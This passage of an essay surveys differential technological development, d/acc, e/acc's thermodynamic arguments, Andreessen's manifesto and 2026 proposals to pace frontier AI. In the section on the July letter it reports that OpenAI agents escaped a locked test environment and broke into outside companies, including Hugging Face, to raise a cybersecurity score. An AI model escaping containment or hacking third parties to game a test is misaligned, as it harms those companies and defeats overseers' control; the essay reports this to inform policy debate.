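In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term for the underlying principle to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought governments probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others.

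Nielsen also explains why markets supply safety well in some industries and badly in others. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed within a year. Customers saw the danger at once, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets supply much less safety when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on people who didn't buy the product. A company that sells tools for designing viruses might lose no customers even if its tools led to an epidemic on another continent.

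### Why the order of arrival matters

In his sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Strong air filtration is already common indoors. Pocket detectors receive an update for the new virus within a day, and instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when a detector sounds and stay at home if they test positive. These precautions and the filtration bring transmission below one new infection per case, and the outbreak dies out.

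As an example with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filtration halves that number, and the precautions cut the remaining transmission by 60%. An outbreak starts with 100 cases and passes through ten rounds of infection, with no shortage of people to infect.

| Defences in place | New infections per case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
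| None | 4 | about 105 million |
| Filtration only | 2 | about 102,000 |
| Precautions only | 1.6 | about 11,000 |
| Both | 0.8 | about 11 |

Neither measure stops the outbreak alone. A vaccine helps only once people have received it. If a round of infection takes five days and the vaccine takes a month to arrive, six rounds pass first, and an unchecked outbreak is by then producing about 410,000 new cases per round. Filtration works from the first day, even against viruses that nobody has identified yet, provided they spread through the air.

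Suppose that cheap tools for designing such viruses arrive in ten years and that good filtration reaches most buildings in fifteen. If the chance of a release is 2% a year, the chance of at least one during the five unprotected years is nearly 10%. Speeding up filtration by five years would eliminate those five years of exposure, and so would delaying the design tools by five years. Both technologies would still eventually exist.

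If everything moves twice as fast instead, the tools arrive in five years and the filtration in seven and a half, which shortens the gap to two and a half years and cuts the risk to about 5%. Accelerationists who oppose any steering can fairly point to this benefit. But general acceleration never makes the filtration arrive first, and in practice it may not shorten the gap at all. A design tool can spread as quickly as software, while workers have to install filtration in millions of buildings, so this kind of defence needs to start earlier.

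Bostrom made a similar argument for building superintelligence early. He expected such AI, far more capable than people, to shorten the interval between the invention of destructive self-replicating nanobots and the deployment of defences against them. Nielsen objects that this holds only if superintelligence doesn't help attackers more than defenders.

### Who decides what counts as defensive

In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies that reduce risk, though few people now would call it defensive. He also listed surveillance, which Buterin, applying nearly the same principle, treats as one of the main threats.

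Nielsen gives further examples. A missile shield only stops missiles, but a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with AI, which is why Buterin makes them central to his plans, but they might also give companies or governments a way to influence people's thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance, but the example shows that whether a technology is defensive depends on who holds it and what they intend, as well as on how it works.

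Buterin replies that people also disagree about what increases freedom, and nobody concludes that freedom is a useless idea. That answer is reasonable for air filters and fire-resistant materials but less satisfying for AI, where the hard cases are the important ones. An AI system that finds flaws in software is equally useful to the engineer who wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to break in, and its effect depends largely on which of them gets it first. Giving the engineer a head start requires somebody to control access. For dual-use technologies like this one, defence therefore conflicts with decentralisation, and both are among Buterin's four d's.

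Buterin has some evidence that people distrust any single controller of AI. In nine small social-media polls, he asked whether respondents would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and the majority chose delay every time. The people who answer his polls don't represent the public, but he takes the result as a warning to anyone who hopes to concentrate AI in one trusted institution.

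Buterin would instead let many people decide what to fund. He has worked on quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of the individual donations to a project and squares the total. A common fund pays the difference between the donations and the resulting amount. This rewards broad support, since a hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 secures only $100. Buterin accepts the criticism that the method can turn into a popularity contest in which obscure but essential work gets nothing. In a newer scheme, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to cases the jurors didn't see.

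These methods select things to speed up, but Bostrom's principle also requires somebody to hold dangerous things back. Buterin's experience with this was discouraging. He persuaded one funding programme to let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. Nielsen more modestly suggests that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reassessing which technologies reduce risk, since earlier judgments may be wrong. That would improve the advice, but someone would still have to act on it.

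### If there is little time

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from people who work on AI safety. They said that if the world had fifty years to prepare, it could concentrate on building good defences. But they argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin concedes that in 2023 he had offered little more than a vague call to avoid risky forms of superintelligence.

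Buterin now supports two measures. The first is legal liability, mainly for those who use AI and for the companies that provide or develop it. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable when an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every operator of a laboratory or data centre a reason to secure their equipment. The second measure, if liability proves too weak, is a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every such chip in the world, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin considers armies the most likely source of an AI disaster.

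He describes both measures as stopgaps, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today. He thinks a pause is worth having only if people use the time to build the filters, vaccines and secure software he advocates under d/acc. A pause would also require the kind of central authority he set out to avoid, since any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's industrial AI chips by refusing to sign.

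## Effective accelerationism and the market case for speed

Buterin named d/acc in response to e/acc, whose founders reject the kind of steering he proposes. Guillaume Verdon, the best-known founder of e/acc, defends this position with physics. The investor Marc Andreessen reaches much the same conclusion from economics, and his argument does not depend on Verdon's physics.

### How the movement began

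Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and then founded Extropic, a company that designs computer hardware for AI. He posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed his name in December 2023. In an online conversation in March 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), he said that he had set up anonymous accounts and met a user called bayeslord and a few others, who talked about the meaning of life and where everything was going. They bonded by making fun of effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and Verdon's circle saw them as hall monitors who wanted to control other people's lives. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism".

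According to The New Atlantis, several readers of the May 2022 launch tweet asked what e/acc was. Beff and bayeslord explained it that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they called a physics-first view of the movement. Verdon's tone is more religious elsewhere. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he accuses others of building a god in the human image and says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

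### The argument from physics

Beff begins with the origin of life. Sunlight or chemical fuel supplies free energy, energy that can do work. He claims that matter supplied with free energy rearranges itself into forms that capture more of it and turn it into entropy, roughly the disorder of heat spread among many molecules. He says the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this. Living things do it well because they copy themselves, and each copy also captures energy.

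Verdon then extends the pattern to intelligence, companies and states. Intelligence helps an organism find resources on a much shorter timescale than evolution does. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and they compete for resources inside a civilization, which is a still larger organism. Capitalism moves resources towards whichever of them proves useful, so he counts it as a form of intelligence, an idea he credits to Land. If all this is one process, then people who build smarter machines are continuing something that started with the first cells. He doesn't think the intelligence has to be human, and he expects minds to move into machines in order to spread to the stars.

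The notes switch between "free energy" and "utility" as if capturing one meant gaining the other. But free energy is a physical quantity measured in joules, while utility depends on what somebody wants. A forest fire, for example, releases in a few hours the energy that trees took decades to store, but is of very little use to anyone.

### England's inequality

For the physics, Verdon relies on Jeremy England. England's best-known result, published in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the least heat that something must release when it copies itself.

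He started from the fact that any microscopic event can in principle run backwards. If the forward event releases heat, the backward event is less probable, and its probability shrinks exponentially as the heat increases. England sorted the possible arrangements of molecules into those that contain one replicator and those that contain two. Averaging over them, he found that the entropy produced in going from one replicator to two is at least the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that change divided by the probability of its reverse. Over a short time, the chance of making a copy is proportional to the growth rate, and the chance of losing one is proportional to the decay rate. The bound then becomes:

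β Δq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

- g is the growth rate, the number of copies each replicator makes per unit of time.
- δ is the decay rate, at which each replicator turns back into exactly the raw materials it came from. A durable replicator has a small δ.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Δq is the average heat that the replicator releases into its surroundings while making one copy.
- β is one divided by the temperature of the surroundings, with temperature in units of energy. Multiplying by β converts heat into entropy.
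- Δs is the change in entropy inside the system. Building an orderly copy out of scattered molecules tends to make it negative.

The left side is the total entropy that one act of copying produces. A replicator that grows faster, lasts longer or is more orderly must therefore release more heat. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) adds that this heat must come from energy stored in the ingredients or from work that an outside source does on the system.

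A 2012 draft of England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* applies its lower bound on heat to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. The half-life is about 35,000 times the doubling time, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10.5. England calculated a minimum of 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the measured value is near 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises its minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction can't supply that much heat, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed.

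England also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times its minimum heat when it divides. He was impressed by how little heat it wastes, which makes his work an odd starting point for a philosophy that calls for as much dissipation as possible.

### What the inequality leaves open

England's result is a lower bound on the heat a replicator must dissipate. It doesn't imply that replicators tend to dissipate as much as possible, just as the minimum fuel needed for a flight doesn't imply that airlines try to burn as much as they can. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, the mathematical physicist Ruelle (2015) reworked England's approach with deterministic laws in place of random ones. He describes one consequence of England's formula as giving a replicator that dissipates more heat the *potential* to grow faster. An electric heater dissipates plenty of energy without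 reproducing, so dissipation alone doesn't cause growth; it only raises the limit on how fast a replicator can grow.

Even as a limit on growth, the formula has a problem, because it assumes that a replicator has both a constant growth rate g and a constant decay rate δ. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that a replicator catalyzes its own production, and a catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions. If existing copies greatly speed up the assembly of new ones, they must also greatly speed up the reverse. In the simplest case, this reverse reaction needs two copies to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population. No real replicator can therefore have both constant rates.

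Real bacteria mostly die and leave waste, which is a different process from growth in reverse. Kolchinsky sets δ to the death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The bound then requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimates the actual amount at about 330 billion. The inequality holds, but the bound is far too low to tell us much about bacteria. Kolchinsky does not dispute the underlying physics, in which entropy production limits how likely a process is to run in reverse.

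The notes rely mainly on dissipative adaptation, a later idea of England's that compares how likely a system is to end up in different states while an outside source feeds it energy. All else being equal, the system is more likely to end up in a state that it reaches by absorbing and dissipating more of that energy. Often all else is not equal, because some states are hard to reach and some are easy to leave. England warned in 2015 that dissipation need not keep rising. For example, a sound that makes a glass vibrate may shatter it, and the pieces no longer absorb the sound in the same way.

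None of this predicts what will happen to AI. The number of copies of an AI model in use depends on customers, chips and laws, and engineers work to do the same computation with less heat. Verdon could fairly reply that cheaper computation leads people to use more of it, so total energy use rises anyway. That is often true, but for economic reasons, and finding out when it holds requires looking at the market for computing.

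### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if physics did point towards ever more intelligence, Beff's conclusion that people should follow this "will of the universe" would still need a premise about value, as the philosopher David Hume pointed out of such arguments in the eighteenth century. Smallpox replicated extremely successfully for centuries, but health workers had eradicated it by 1980, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to do so.

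Civilization would be a poor way to produce entropy if that were the goal. Physicists assign far more entropy to black holes than to all the stars and gas in the observable universe, so a civilization that kept two black holes from merging could offset all the entropy it had ever produced. Verdon would probably say that he cares about intelligence and consciousness rather than heat itself, and the notes do mention carrying "the light of consciousness" to other stars. In that case, the goal comes from his own values, and the thermodynamics is only a claim about what will help achieve it.

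The movement's main reply is that the universe's course will prevail whether or not it is right. The notes predict that adaptive systems will eventually outperform static ones and that evolution favours higher intelligence. On Twitter, e/acc supporters have applied this to morality, arguing that cultures compete and that the surviving values are the ones that help their holders grow, so what ought to be and what is likely will converge.

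This is a prediction about which values will be common, and it doesn't show that those values are right. If a brutal empire conquered every free country, that would show it was strong, but it wouldn't justify its values. The prediction is also less certain than it sounds. A society that delays one technology for ten years can still make progress in others, and countries with strict rules for aircraft and medicines are among the richest and most inventive in the world. Selection also eliminates reckless lineages that grow quickly and then destroy themselves, and unlike slow rivals, they can't catch up later.

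The reply does show that a country, like Land's owners, may lose out if it slows down alone. That is a good reason to want an agreement that covers its rivals, but it doesn't justify going faster where everyone would be better off going slower.

Competition would also have to favour consciousness for Verdon to get what he wants. The notes dismiss the worry about "zombie" AI (highly intelligent systems with no inner experience) on the grounds that such systems would be at a disadvantage. The notes support this only with a conjecture that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. If a machine can do the same work without experience and at lower cost, the competition that Verdon trusts would select the unconscious machine.

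### Andreessen's upward spiral

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early web-browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), posted his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. According to an encyclopedia entry, it makes about 108 statements in 15 parts, most of which he asserts without much argument. One part, "The Techno-Capital Machine", takes its title from Land.

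Andreessen's machine is Land's loop between markets and technology, in which profits pay for inventions and inventions bring more profit. The Free Market Futurist quotes a passage in which Andreessen names intelligence and energy as the cornerstones of this loop, "ideas, and the power to make them real". AI matters so much to him because it would increase the supply of intelligence.

Andreessen drops Land's ending, in which the process discards people, and says that it works for them. He says the machine never stops and "spirals continuously upward". Fortune (2023) objected that he had left out centuries of market crashes. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) makes a broader complaint in its title. Crashes alone wouldn't refute Andreessen's claim, since economies have grown over the long run despite them. But past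 growth doesn't show that the process will always benefit the people in it, especially once machines can do their jobs.

A stronger argument for markets concerns knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the information an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central office could collect it in time. If a factory fire makes memory chips scarce, the price rises, and thousands of firms decide separately whether to pay more, redesign a product or wait, without needing to know about the fire. For this reason, Andreessen calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and a form of intelligence. Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody can know in advance what the technology is good for, so many people should be free to experiment with it.

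Beff adds Ronald Fisher's theorem from biology that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. For example, suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms that grow by 2% a year and half in firms that grow by 4%. The average growth rate is 3%, and it starts to rise by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain ground. If the two halves grow by 0% and 6% instead, the average is still 3% but rises nine times as fast. Rules that make every firm behave alike therefore slow improvement.

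The notes go further and call top-down control of a complex society practically impossible, because officials see only part of what is going on and use models that are too simple, and because corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. These are sound warnings against planning the whole economy, but they are less persuasive against limits on particular harms. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without predicting how the air will move, and governments took lead out of petrol without needing to know how to run a refinery.

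### What prices leave out

Fisher's theorem, applied to firms, is only about growth. A factory that grows because it dumps waste in a river counts as fitter than a clean competitor with higher costs. Economists call the harm from the waste an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Hayek's argument has the same gap. Prices can gather what buyers and sellers know about the things they trade, but they leave out harm to bystanders, as in Nielsen's example of the company that sells tools for designing viruses.

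An AI company might earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model six months early, with a 1% chance that the early release causes $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million, far more than the company would gain. But a company with $2 billion of assets can't lose more than that, even if courts hold it liable for all the damage. Its own expected loss is $20 million, less than the extra earnings, so it goes ahead.

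Externalities can also favour speed. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and consumers got most of the rest. If the early release in the example also brought customers and imitators $2 billion of benefits, the company would be right to hurry, but those benefits wouldn't appear in its accounts. Accelerationists would also count the lives that earlier medical advances could save. Both cases are a problem for Andreessen because the speed that companies choose is no evidence of the best speed when they bear only a small part of the harm or receive only a small part of the benefit.

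He shows little interest in the harm. VentureBeat reports that his list of enemies includes ESG, environmental and social standards for investors, and "trust and safety", technology companies' work against abuse of their products. Both are voluntary attempts to account for costs that prices miss. They may work badly, but a person who rejects both government rules and the companies' own efforts needs another way to deal with externalities, and neither the techno-capital machine nor thermodynamics provides one.

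### Rules that protect incumbents

Fortune notes that the manifesto mentions regulation only once, where Andreessen lists "regulatory capture" among the enemies, next to corruption, monopolies and cartels. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and established companies then use those rules to keep competitors out.

Andreessen had made the argument at greater length that June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that two groups supported American laws against selling alcohol. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was harmful, while bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks AI regulation also has Baptists, who fear disaster. He sees its bootleggers as the heads of large AI companies who would profit if the government licensed only a few suppliers,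 and he expects them to get what they want.

If an AI licence costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The large company may welcome the licence despite the cost, because it removes a competitor. Open-source developers, who give their models away, may have no revenue to cover the cost.

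This risk is real, so a company's support for a regulation doesn't prove that the regulation is good. But the risk counts against only some rules. Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold for revenue or computing power, and a law can make companies pay for the damage they cause without requiring licences. A safety rule can also address a real danger even if incumbents benefit from it. Some drugs are poisonous, for example, even though pharmaceutical companies gain from the high cost of the clinical trials that test them.

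Andreessen's suspicion applies to investors too. Mother Jones points out that his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, and investors can profit from weak rules just as incumbents can profit from strict ones. The article also quotes him calling innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic", and quotes Verdon's advice to put money into start-ups rather than charity. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* concludes that e/acc, like effective altruism, puts a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. Self-interest is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but an investor who profits from a conclusion may still be right.

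### Concentration without regulators

A market can end up with few sellers for reasons other than regulation. An AI company has to pay to train a model before it can serve any customers. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million users spends $10 per user, while a company with a million users spends $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, which brings it more users. This is also an upward spiral, but it widens the lead of a few companies over the rest.

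Market concentration weakens the case for leaving markets alone. Fisher's theorem depends on variety, which selection reduces as successful firms replace the others. Hayek's argument depends on many people making separate decisions. Andreessen believes that markets prevent monopolies, and new companies have often overturned old ones, as his own career shows. But where the cost of entry keeps rising, someone, usually a government, may have to enforce competition.

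Verdon's preferred remedy is to spread the technology widely. In the headline of its 2024 interview with him, Reason asked whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. People who own the machines that run their AI depend less on a company or government that might cut them off. The theme was prominent again in his April 2026 debate with Buterin. The running order from a16z crypto gives about 18 minutes to open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and about 21 to thermodynamics, entropy and civilization. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) introduces the debate as being about whether anyone can or should steer AI, and who benefits if power is concentrated or spread out.

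Wide ownership reduces the danger from any single owner but increases the number of owners who might do harm. If each person with a dangerous tool has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 1% with ten owners and 63% with a thousand. Accelerationists who favour open AI expect the other 999 to defend themselves with the same technology. That works if the defences are ready when the attack comes. Buterin wants people to build them beforehand, whereas e/acc leaves the timing to the market.

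## People who expect acceleration and want to slow it

Many of the people who want to slow AI down work for the companies that build it. Like accelerationists, they believe AI has begun to speed up its own development, but they doubt that competition between companies will produce a safe pace.

Land argued that the time for making decisions keeps shrinking, so the public always acts too late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also sees AI moving faster than political institutions. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares these institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He proposes what he and others call pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable ("frontier") models so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

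### Less time to correct each model

The argument for pacing goes roughly as follows.

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.
2. Each new generation therefore arrives sooner than the last.
3. People still need about as long as before to find a model's faults and correct them.
4. Companies therefore start using a model to build the next one before they have corrected its faults, and may pass the faults on.
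5. The damage a faulty model can do grows with its capability, until some of it can't be undone.
6. If companies slowed down, they could use the time to make their models much safer.
7. They should therefore slow down.

Suppose engineers need four months to correct a model, and the gaps between successive models are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. They finish correcting the first model eight months before the second arrives, and the second model two months before the third arrives. The fourth model arrives a month before they finish correcting the third, and at least two more arrive while they are correcting the fourth.

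Like Land's claim about decision time, this argument depends on progress accelerating in the strict sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that it does, writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build AI.

The third step is open to doubt, because AI can also help find faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of the technology. If checking sped up as much as building, the engineers would keep their margin. But according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

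The sixth step is the weakest. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of that time were too limited to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models give them plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) shares the worry but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes. This matters because the United States might be able to take an extra year without losing its lead over China, but it couldn't take many years without a treaty.

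### The July letter and the September essay

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training its models.

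A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among the signers on the first day. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the total at 1,224 a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

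They wanted tools because AI companies are in the same position as Land's owners. A company that slows down alone loses customers, so they all carry on even if they would all prefer a slower race. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. The companies could all slow down if they had a way to verify what the others were doing and a penalty for cheating.

Amodei went further on September 12. His first reason for slowing down was the faster progress, and his second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps.

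- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and the way it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
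- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said that Amodei was right. Altman agreed about pacing and also supported the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Testing may delay a release, but a company can keep building its next model in the meantime, so Hassabis's proposal would not necessarily slow development.

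### What the companies slowed

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. OpenAI has also accepted some form of embedded evaluators.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and to fix over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei says no incident caused the delay and that he will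 extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, and he admits they will make up some of the lost time.

Both companies paused without an agreement, so the prisoner's dilemma is not absolute. But the pauses lasted only weeks or months, and their rivals did not pause with them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

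### Speed limits

On November 30, Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Three concern risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. After a company trains a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60–90 days before using that model to develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days.

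Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison works mathematically, because a compulsory wait stops the time needed for each round of improvement from shrinking towards zero. In the earlier runaway example, ten doublings of capability took just under 24 months. If each doubling needs a new model, a 14-day wait after each one raises the total to between 28 and 29 months, and a 90-day wait raises it to about 54 months.

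The length of the wait also limits how fast capability can grow. The 14-day wait that Amodei's company has adopted still allows 26 doublings a year, which would multiply capability by about 67 million, so it would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion. The 90-day wait in the law he wants allows only four doublings, which would multiply capability by 16, so it would slow an explosion considerably.

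Both figures overstate the rule's effect because they are based on the assumption that nothing happens during the wait. People would keep working on the next model with the help of older ones. A company might also split a large improvement into several small ones, none of which made the model "much more capable".

Under the fifth principle, the law would limit the pace of AI development itself. Amodei wants an agency to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not specify the thresholds.

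OpenAI suggested a way to measure them the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, which society could relax as safety methods improve. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting what comes next is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently. Training a finished model on practical tasks can also improve it without changing its perplexity. UA.News adds that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

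A third option is to limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and have independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then move chips from capability research to safety work and serving customers. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The company would develop AI more slowly but could earn more from its existing products, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a pause. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

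### Why others refuse

President Trump objects to pacing mainly because of China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. The objection is serious, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that pacing would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it.

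Chinese officials rejected the idea too, calling it fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Their suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also calls a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. An agreement on those terms could keep Chinese companies in second place. Chinese officials might still accept one if they came to fear an accident more than being second, but they would have to believe that the Americans were slowing down too.

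The US government has taken steps that give officials more information about AI companies and more control over them, without limiting the pace of development. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June order from the Commerce Department that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. In August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their general release. Since Amodei's first essay, the government has also backed steps similar to embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry, and has agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

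David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people to capture regulators. This is Andreessen's Baptists-and-bootleggers argument, with Anthropic as the bootlegger. Critics found new support for the accusation in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

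Amodei has since argued publicly that states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he adds that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. His rules would also exempt smaller companies, which would remove much of the burden on start-ups but not on companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since the rules would apply to them as soon as they caught up.

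Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Buterin's soft pause also leaves open how to control such officials. Embedded evaluators don't solve this problem because they watch companies, not regulators.

Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. Texas Public Radio describes him as a leading voice against a slowdown and in favour of light regulation. He has a commercial interest in this position, because a slower race could mean fewer chip orders. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that when Huang testified before Congress, he mostly said he did not know or could not recall.

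Opponents of regulation have also organised for elections. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political committee that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want regulation. Brockman later signed OpenAI's statement in favour of limits. Opposing regulation and supporting limits are compatible if he wants the industry to set the limits itself, and OpenAI's silence about the government's role is consistent with that.

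### Asking for a slower pace while speeding up

In November, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two weeks later, the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Critics can reasonably ask whether its chief executive means what he says about slowing down.

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has to be near the front to influence other AI companies, a strategy he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing them. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that the strategy sets off two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not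 justify the second if even the best practices are inadequate.

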